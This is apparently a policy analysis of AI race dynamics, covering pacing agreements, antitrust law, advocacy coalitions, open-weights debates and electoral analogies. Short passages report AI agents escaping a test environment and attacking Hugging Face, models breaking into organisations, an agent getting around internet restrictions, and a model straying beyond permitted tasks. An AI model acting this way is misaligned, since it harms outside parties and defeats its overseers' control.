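Faster news about whether a rival has stopped helps in the end, but it can first make firms more likely to race. Two firms with 48 per cent trust could both stop at once if news took eight years, but would always race if it took five. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. When news takes one year, stopping first becomes attractive because a rational rival will soon follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 18 per cent.

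Fast detection can't entirely replace trust. In this example, both firms race until disaster if trust is below 20 per cent, even if each would learn immediately that the other had stopped. Inspecting a rival's computers can show what it is doing today, but is weaker evidence of whether its chief executive would ever agree to stop.

### What the companies said, did and signed

Statements by leaders of AI companies largely fit the coordination problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

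A month later, Anthropic weakened its own commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The coalition example partly supports the change, since rivals can free-ride on an unconditional promise. But Anthropic made pausing depend on its lead rather than on whether others paused too. If several closely matched companies adopted that rule, none of them would ever pause, and leads at the frontier have recently been tiny.

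Companies paused parts of their work in the summer after accidents of their own. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its Astra model six days after the hold ended.

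Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are weak evidence that rivals can slow down together. They happened around the same time, but each company was responding to its own failures, which put it at risk of lawsuits, lost customers and regulation regardless of what its competitors did. The pauses do show that a developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks and remain at the frontier.

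On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, like the supervisors who work inside large banks. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into software on its own might have to pass certain safety tests before its developer trained it further. Developers might also limit computing power, the kinds of training they do or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, this coordination would extend to other countries, including undemocratic ones, with inspections.

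Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, though *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes them as endorsing "variations" of the call. It is much easier to agree that the industry should slow down than to agree on how much, when and who checks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy dangerous products. Developers do have that incentive when a chatbot insults its users, but it is weaker when the danger falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

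The most concrete result was that Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise slows development directly, but if evaluators can report what they find, they reduce the secrecy that makes pacing hard to sustain. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's later share-listing documents, the company was still offering to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

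OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks, Reuters reported. OpenAI gave up more than it had in the August pause, but it again acted alone and did not ask rivals to do the same.

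The closest thing to a joint agreement is the White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. The reported terms do not limit the speed of development. Meta signed the accord without having supported a slowdown, so signing it does not show that a company would accept one.

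By the autumn of 2026, developers had publicly favoured joint restraint and had paused individually, but the accord they signed did not require any of them to slow down. Amodei's second step would have required this, but he acknowledged that competition law was an obstacle.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight describes two tests that courts apply. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

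Sharing safety information carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signs of an intrusion and the defences against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't cover the pace of development or release dates. The statement also assumes that companies don't share information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

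Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum gives competitors a regular place to talk about safety, but it has no power to make a member pause. If it tried to limit how fast its members develop AI, it would face the same competition law as any other group of competitors.

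Agreeing on safety standards carries more legal risk, and how much depends largely on what the standard does. A shared test for dangerous capabilities leaves each company free to pass it as fast as it can, but a standard can also stop companies from competing to be safer. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars, according to Clubic, after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers would take less legal risk by agreeing on a minimum level of testing than by agreeing on a maximum.

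Agreements to limit output carry the most legal risk, and a promise to train no model above a certain size, or to release nothing for six months, looks like a limit on output or quality. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court regards as a bare restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competition makes AI unsafe.

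Lawyers disagree about how widely this precedent applies. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law protects it as an "ancillary" restraint, one that serves a wider legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers' own statements have put them in a difficult position, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow from them.

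Bergmayer's approach is safer in court and would also make Lawrence's argument easier to win. A restraint has to be ancillary to something else, so developers would need a real joint project, such as shared safety tests, that could not work without the delay. An agreement only to delay would not qualify.

Competition law is strictest about the parts of an agreement that matter most in the game theory. To slow down together, each company must expect restraint from its rivals and learn quickly about their unreleased models, but competition lawyers advise companies not to promise rivals restraint or tell them their plans. Independent evaluators could ease this conflict by checking each company and publishing their findings, so that the companies need not exchange plans directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm decides to slow down as long as the other does, without signing an agreement.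 US law generally allows competitors to behave alike if each decides for itself.

Customers have already asked a court to decide when developers' independent decisions become an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in California on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through Amodei's essay and the replies to it, and that paying customers would get less for their money. They also cite a statement on pacing that employees of the companies signed in July.

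The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. But supportive posts on the day an essay is published are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when they don't say who will slow down, by how much or when. More precise commitments between developers would be more credible, but they would also strengthen the case against the developers.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to allow them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from competition law that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

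Officials from both parties were sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, thought genuine work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns, and Mondaq mentions reports that the department was considering new guidance.

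Competition experts mostly took a similar view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers published on 17 November. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the authorities. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another objected to asking competition authorities to weigh safety against competition, saying they have neither the mandate nor the expertise. This respondent preferred guidance because the authorities can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

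Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests, incident reports and evaluators, but it is less suitable for a joint limit on training. A review letter describes what the Justice Department intends to do. It doesn't stop customers from suing, and the September case shows that they will. Congress has given some research ventures partial protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason and, if they notify the authorities, reduces the damages they may have to pay. Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete for pacing agreements. Kanter's answer therefore holds for most of what developers do together on safety, but not for the limits on development in Amodei's second step.

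An exemption would make such limits legal but not stable. A developer could still cheat, or stay outside and free-ride, and Chinese developers wouldn't have to join. A law that required every US developer to meet the same limits would solve more of the problem. Companies that merely obey a law aren't conspiring, and a regulator could punish those that break it. One of the Chamber's respondents preferred regulation, arguing that developers have already shown that their own incentives don't keep the public safe.

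### A voluntary matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that would help pairs of developers share computing power, data and research results, and charge them a fee for each deal. The fees would fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The scheme needs neither a government nor a promise to slow down. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Cooperation does harm in this case by bringing powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe.

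The proposal builds on Tan's model and its suicide region, where developers deploy AI although they expect to lose by it. Kapelko shows that this region exists only if

(1 − π) × *D* > *I* × *S* / (1 − 2*S*)

where π is the probability that the system is safe, *D* the loss from a disaster, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. If *I* is 1, *S* is 20 per cent and *D* is 10, the region disappears once the system is at least 96.7 per cent likely to be safe. The matchmaker's fund is supposed to pay for enough research to reach that level before anyone deploys.

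Developers would take part if the fee were lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. Kapelko expects the fee to meet these conditions easily, but it also has to cover the harm, which grows with the size of the disaster. Suppose two developers are worth 100 each and a deal makes them worth 10 per cent more, a joint gain of 20. Suppose also that research makes a system safe at a rate of 5 per cent a year, deployment is five years away and the developers' value grows by 10 per cent a year. Kapelko's formula then sets the fee at about 7.8 per cent of the cost of a disaster. The fee exceeds the gain if a disaster would cost more than about 257, or 1.3 times the two companies' combined value.

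A catastrophe that killed many people would cost far more than that, so developers would refuse the properly priced deal. This would be good for safety, because the deal would do more harm than good, but it would leave the fund empty. The matchmaker could attract customers by lowering the fee, but it would then help developers speed up without charging them for the danger. The scheme therefore works best for moderate disasters, although it is needed more for catastrophes.

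Kapelko also acknowledges that research meant to improve safety can make models more capable. If too much of the funded work has this effect, safety cannot catch up, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large number of deals makes things worse even when the spillover is small, because capability speeds up in proportion to the number of deals while the time needed for safety falls only with the square root of that number. Kapelko would fund only projects that pass a test of how closely their results track general capability, but concedes that researchers disagree about how to classify some of the most important work, such as the study of how models work internally.

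The matchmaker also has little power over its customers. Two developers that met through it could make their next deal directly and avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding them from future deals, and argues that this threat works well in a small industry where everyone notices cheating. But excluding a developer would also lose the matchmaker business, since five developers form ten possible pairs and excluding one removes four.

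## How safety advocates form alliances and what splits them

Developers have little reason to slow down alone, so safety advocates press them through laws, public opinion and the developers' own employees. Few advocacy groups can do this by themselves, and their possible allies range from AI researchers to parents, trade unions and people who live near data centres. Three theories from economics and political science give different explanations for which alliances form and which last.

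### Three theories of political alliances

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion. But each developer would have $200 million at stake and each citizen only $20, so most citizens would leave the work to others. Olson thought a large group could still organise if it offered something only contributors receive, as trade unions do with legal help. A group can also succeed if one member cares enough to pay for everything. His theory therefore predicts that developers will out-lobby the public and that safety advocates will depend on rich donors.

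Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework (1988) explains alliances by shared beliefs. He distinguished basic values, beliefs about what causes a problem and how to solve it, and opinions on details. Allies compromise on details but rarely on causes and solutions, so a coalition can last for a decade or more. If this holds for AI, people who fear losing control of advanced AI will probably stay allied even if they disagree about which models a law should cover. They will probably find it harder to work with people who think that fear is hype, even when both groups want audits.

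Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how people with opposite motives can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because legal sellers had to close for the day. The two groups could support the same bans without ever meeting. Yandle's theory predicts that AI safety rules will pass most easily when some developers would profit from them, and that those developers will try to shape the details.

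Government consultations offer a rough test of Olson's theory. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of consultations in three countries, counted 161 individuals and 106 firms among those who answered Australia's call for views on AI. Individuals were the largest group, but almost none of the millions of Australians with a stake in the outcome responded.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 US consultations about AI. They discarded 10,452 short ones, about 80 per cent of which came from individuals, and further exclusions left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

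Under Olson's theory, we would expect well-funded companies to supply most of the evidence, so this result counts against it. But a developer's most useful information may be what it knows about its own models, and there is no published source to cite for that. Citations also don't show whom regulators listened to, and companies can lobby in private meetings.

### What the groups ask for

Groups that press for limits on AI want different things, and several would be satisfied by measures that don't address the others' concerns.

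| Demand | Typical supporters | What would satisfy them | Possible conflict with other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI | Nobody trains more advanced systems | Audits could make further development look acceptable |
| A slower pace | Many developers' employees | Safety work keeps up with capability | Supporters of a halt find it too weak |
| Audits and disclosure | METR, some state lawmakers | Outsiders can check what developers do | Developers can still race if they report it |
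| Child protection | Parents' groups | Chatbots are safer for minors | Age checks worry privacy groups |
| Job protection | Trade unions | Employers can't freely replace staff with AI | Construction unions often want data centres |
| Limits on data centres | Residents, environmental groups | No new centre nearby, or no higher bills and emissions | Building elsewhere leaves the risks of AI unchanged |

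In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, issued the broadest call for a halt. It proposed banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. The two conditions helped attract such different signatories, because people worried about human extinction and people who simply distrusted technology companies could both accept them.

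In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, water use and emissions. A moratorium would also slow AI development, so people who want a halt to that development might welcome it. But many residents would be content if the developer built the centre in another state, which would not help people who worry about the AI systems running in it.

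Another broad alliance formed around the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. AI CERTS's *Unlikely Coalitions Redefine AI Governance Policy Landscape* contrasts the declaration's more than 40 backers with the narrow academic support for earlier petitions. However, AI CERTS sells training and is a weak source on politics.

An opponent can split such alliances by giving one member what it wants. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to draft a national law that would override many state AI laws (federal preemption) but exempt state child-safety laws. Parents' groups then had less reason to fight the plan, while groups that relied on state disclosure laws could still lose those laws.

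Party loyalty can also split safety advocates. AI policy in the United States looked bipartisan at first, as Schiff observes in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators. California's SB 53, a 2025 bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, passed the state Senate 37 to 0 before lawmakers expanded it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

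Winning one demand can also lead advocates to ask for more. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to slow down together. This can partly reassure supporters of a halt who worry that disclosure laws will make people complacent, because the lawmakers who had done most for such laws did not think they were enough.

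### AI safety and AI ethics

One of the longest-running splits is between AI safety researchers, who have often focused on loss of control and other catastrophes, and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination. It became bitter in 2023, when safety advocates circulated a letter calling for a six-month pause and then a one-sentence statement on extinction. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics accused some signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others objected that they were ignoring urgent humanitarian and environmental harms. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference".

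*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers with a co-authorship network. It links people who have written papers together and leaves out anyone with only one paper, which reduces the network to 4,564 authors, about 22 per cent of the total. It finds that the two communities mostly work apart. Co-authorship is only indirect evidence about political alliances, since people who never write a paper together can still support the same bill.

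A discourse network comes closer to what Sabatier had in mind because it links people who make the same arguments. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) uses this method to study the German debate.

The policy proposals seem less divided than the researchers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to proposals on antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil rights and safety, and its main finding is that these categories overlap. But topic models count words, so proposals to require audits and to forbid them could look almost identical.

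If the overlap is real, the two communities could cooperate without settling their dispute. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. It suggests military AI and tools that manipulate people as possible subjects. Such agreements may last long enough to pass a law, but Sabatier would expect them to be fragile, because allies who disagree about the cause of a problem will want different things as soon as circumstances change.

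### The letter on military uses of AI

In February 2026, a large group of Google and OpenAI employees used "We Will Not Be Divided" to ask their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US Department of Defense use their models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They believed the department was telling each company that the others might give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They tried to solve this coordination problem by making their companies' positions public.

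A call for limits on military AI drew about 200 signatures in its first day or so, more than 160 of them from people at Google, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later reached nearly 900. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. A source told Axios that OpenAI hoped to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud and out of weapons (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026).

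The united front broke hours after Anthropic's talks failed, when OpenAI reached its own deal with the department and seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. When Anthropic sued the government for labelling it a supply-chain risk, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported it in a court filing.

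Google employees had more success in 2018, when their protests helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. But Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the government still got the technology. The organisers in 2026 tried to avoid this by recruiting in two companies, but they failed because a single company was willing to supply the government.

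### Pacing the Frontier

The next campaign drew more support from the top of the industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", and the total later rose to 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees had signed the open letter on the right to warn the public, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill.

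The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It therefore had support from company leaders as well as lower-ranking staff. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Support varied a lot between companies. By one count on the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and xAI was conspicuously absent (discussed in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Signing was presumably easier at companies that had endorsed the letter, but 267 of the first 1,134 signatories still withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

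The cautious wording helped the organisers attract so many signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to use it, because a blunter letter would have lost signatures. The letter is an example of an incompletely theorised agreement, and the signatories' disagreement about the risks will return if someone has to decide when to use the tools.

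Other critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the companies "could just stop". The prisoner's dilemma explains why none of them would stop alone. But a company sacrifices almost nothing by asking the government for tools, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would give up. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US companies slowed down. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection by asking for an international effort, but they didn't explain how to get China to join.

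Politicians and companies built on the letter. Congressman Ted Lieu connected it to a proposed "kill switch" bill, and six weeks later Amodei published his own plan for pacing.

### The open-weights letter

Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", a rival coalition published its own letter. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the response. Nvidia's copy of the letter lists the first version's 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Nvidia. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

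The signatories wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and help people defend against cyberattacks. They conceded that a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it, but thought relying on a few closed models was also dangerous because outsiders can't detect their failures.

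A company's business model helps predict which side it takes on open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That fits Nvidia, which sells chips to model developers, and Anthropic, which sells closed models. But Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, and both signed in support.

OpenAI supported both letters within a week. The letters don't directly contradict each other, since one objects to restrictions now and the other calls for the means to slow development later. But an effective system for slowing development would probably have to cover open-weight models near the frontier, because otherwise anyone with enough computing power could keep improving them. The open-weights coalition would then have to decide whether that restriction was still premature.

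Meta was openly divided. On the day its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Many supporters of open models suspect that safety rules are designed to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies which call for regulation often help to write it, and turn public fears into "private moats". Regulators are especially vulnerable to capture in AI because the technology changes quickly and the companies know much more about it than regulators do.

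Part of the argument is that a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a rule cost $20 million a year to comply with, Anthropic would spend 0.06 per cent of its revenue on compliance, based on its rate of sales in the first half of 2026. A newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The heaviest duties in SB 53, which became law in September 2025, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The newcomer in the example would pay nothing. A company that grew past the limit would pay 4 per cent of its revenue, a burden that is unlikely to stop a serious challenger.

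The limit on computing power even favours low-cost imitators over incumbents. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times the limit, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than a twentieth of it.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. A rule based on capability would cover developers behind the frontier as soon as they caught up. Open-weight developers would find it harder to satisfy, because they can't watch how people use a downloaded model or withdraw it after a mistake. That difference in risk is real, but the rule would also help companies that sell closed models.

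The companies' past behaviour doesn't fit well with the charge that they support safety rules to protect themselves from competition. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, divided the industry, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta criticised it, Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the bill would have protected incumbents, three of the largest were criticising a rule that favoured them. But this doesn't disprove the charge, because SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes, and a company can oppose a strict rule while supporting a mild one that its rivals find harder to meet.

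Anthropic said in reply to the open-weights letter that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using these models would protect US developers from competition without stopping criminals or foreign governments from using them. He also questioned whether open access helps defenders more than attackers, since a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

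The reply is convincing about the ban, which would have been the most profitable rule for Anthropic, but less so about Amodei's other proposals. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from training models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale. He gives security reasons for both, but both would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Such rules can be good or bad under Yandle's theory. A Sunday ban on alcohol sales could reduce drunkenness while enriching bootleggers, and chip controls could make the world safer while raising Anthropic's profits. It is useful to ask whether a different rule would provide most of the safety with less harm to competition.

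Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, observe that outsiders have trouble answering this question because developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. They think it naive to take developers' advice on regulation at face value, though they don't accuse the developers of lying. They propose independent institutions that would do frontier research, train policymakers and share knowledge without necessarily publishing model weights. Government, industry and philanthropists would permanently guarantee the funding so that the institutions wouldn't have to turn to investors, as OpenAI did.

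### Who pays for advocacy

Safety groups depend on a few donors, as Olson's theory predicts. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021.

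Some of this money has close ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's last private valuation of $965 billion, a founder with a 1 per cent stake would give away $7.7 billion. AI safety would receive only part of that, but even a small part could make the founders some of the field's most important donors.

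Suppose an advocacy group expects a gift of Anthropic shares worth $10 million, and a strict new law would reduce the share price by 30 per cent. If the law passed, the gift would be worth $3 million less. That could discourage the group from supporting the law even if nobody at Anthropic asked it to hold back, and the group's staff might never admit to themselves that the money mattered.

Donors can influence a field more by choosing which groups to fund than by changing what those groups say. If they mostly support people who want to work with developers, those groups will grow and groups that want a halt to AI development will stay small, even if every employee says what he or she thinks. Because donors tend to fund people who already agree with them, it is hard to tell whether a grant has biased a group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received several grants from Open Philanthropy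 and now campaigns for a halt, which would hurt Anthropic badly. This shows that a grant doesn't guarantee agreement, but other groups may be less free to disagree. Better evidence would come from groups that changed their positions soon after gaining or losing a donor.

Groups protect their independence in different ways. METR refuses payment from developers for evaluating their models, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Others publish their donors' names or collect small gifts from members. Small donations make a group less dependent on any one donor, but they are hard to raise because people can benefit from the group's work without giving (Olson's free-rider problem).

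Opponents also use questions about funding to attack advocacy groups. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, for information about their funding and any links to him. Public disclosure makes such suspicions easier to answer, but a small group that is subpoenaed still has to pay a lawyer.

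## Models of elections and markets applied to AI developers

Political scientists have a theory of how many parties survive under a given voting system, and economists have a theory of how far apart competing firms position themselves. Both theories might also apply to AI developers. A newer question is whether competition makes AI models more or less honest with their users.

### Duverger's law

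Duverger's law holds that plurality voting in single-member districts tends to result in two main parties. Under this system, each district elects one person, and the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger wrote in the 1950s that the system "encourages the two-party system". *Are New Parties Shut Out of the UK House of Commons?* (2026) points out that he meant a tendency more than a law.

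Small parties suffer because their votes rarely turn into seats. In the 2015 British general election, the UK Independence Party won 12.6 per cent of the vote and one of 650 seats. Voters notice this and avoid wasting their votes. If A has 45 per cent support, B has 40 and C has 15, C can't win, but its supporters can elect B if most of them prefer B to A.

*Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) models how voters settle on two candidates when they all revise their choices at once. In one example, nine voters start by voting sincerely, which gives A four votes, B three and C two. C's supporters then switch to B to stop A. At the same time, B's supporters, who like A almost as much as B and fear C, switch to A, and A leads by seven to two. With C out of the running, B's original supporters return and B wins by five to four. Voters can misjudge each other like this, and in rare cases they never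 settle. But if two candidates are clearly more popular than the rest, the chance that one round of revisions doesn't narrow the race to those two shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

Several statistical studies broadly support Duverger's law, according to *Computational Modeling in Applied Problems*, but its strength varies even under the same voting rule. On an index where zero means that two parties hold every seat, the House of Commons came closest to zero in 1970, at about 0.02. The law also works district by district, so a country can have more than two strong parties if different ones lead in different places. The Scottish National Party, for example, won 56 seats in 2015 with less than 5 per cent of the national vote.

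### Whether the law fits AI developers

Duverger wrote about elections, and the comparison with AI developers made here is an analogy, not a published result. It depends on three conditions.

| Condition | Voters in a district | AI users | AI investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader gets anything | Yes | No | Partly |
| Each supporter backs one competitor | Yes | No | No |
| Support for a likely loser is wasted | Yes | Rarely | Often |

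Duverger's law applies poorly to users of AI models. A developer with 10 per cent of the customers gets about 10 per cent of the sales and doesn't need a majority. A customer who picks an unpopular model still gets its answers, and many customers use several models at once. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) adds that when customers prefer different models at the same price, a developer without the most capable model can still charge a markup and attract substantial demand. Popularity matters mainly to customers who would find it hard to switch and who worry that a small supplier will go bankrupt.

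Large contracts look more like elections, because the runner-up for an exclusive contract gets nothing. But each contract is like a separate electoral district, so one developer can lead in coding and another among consumers, much as the Scottish National Party leads in Scotland.

Investors resemble strategic voters more closely, because a developer that raises only half of what it needs may never produce a competitive model. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion and 20 investors have $1 billion each. Eight prefer start-up A, seven prefer B and five prefer C. If they all follow their preferences, no start-up can build its model. C's backers therefore have good reason to switch, two to A and three to B, so that both reach $10 billion.

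But the number two in this example comes from the amount of money available, not from a voting rule. With $2 billion each, the same investors could fund four developers. The political scientist Gary Cox extended Duverger's law to districts that elect several members, where strategic voting tends to leave one more serious candidate than there are seats. By analogy, if costs leave room for three developers, investors might seriously consider about four.

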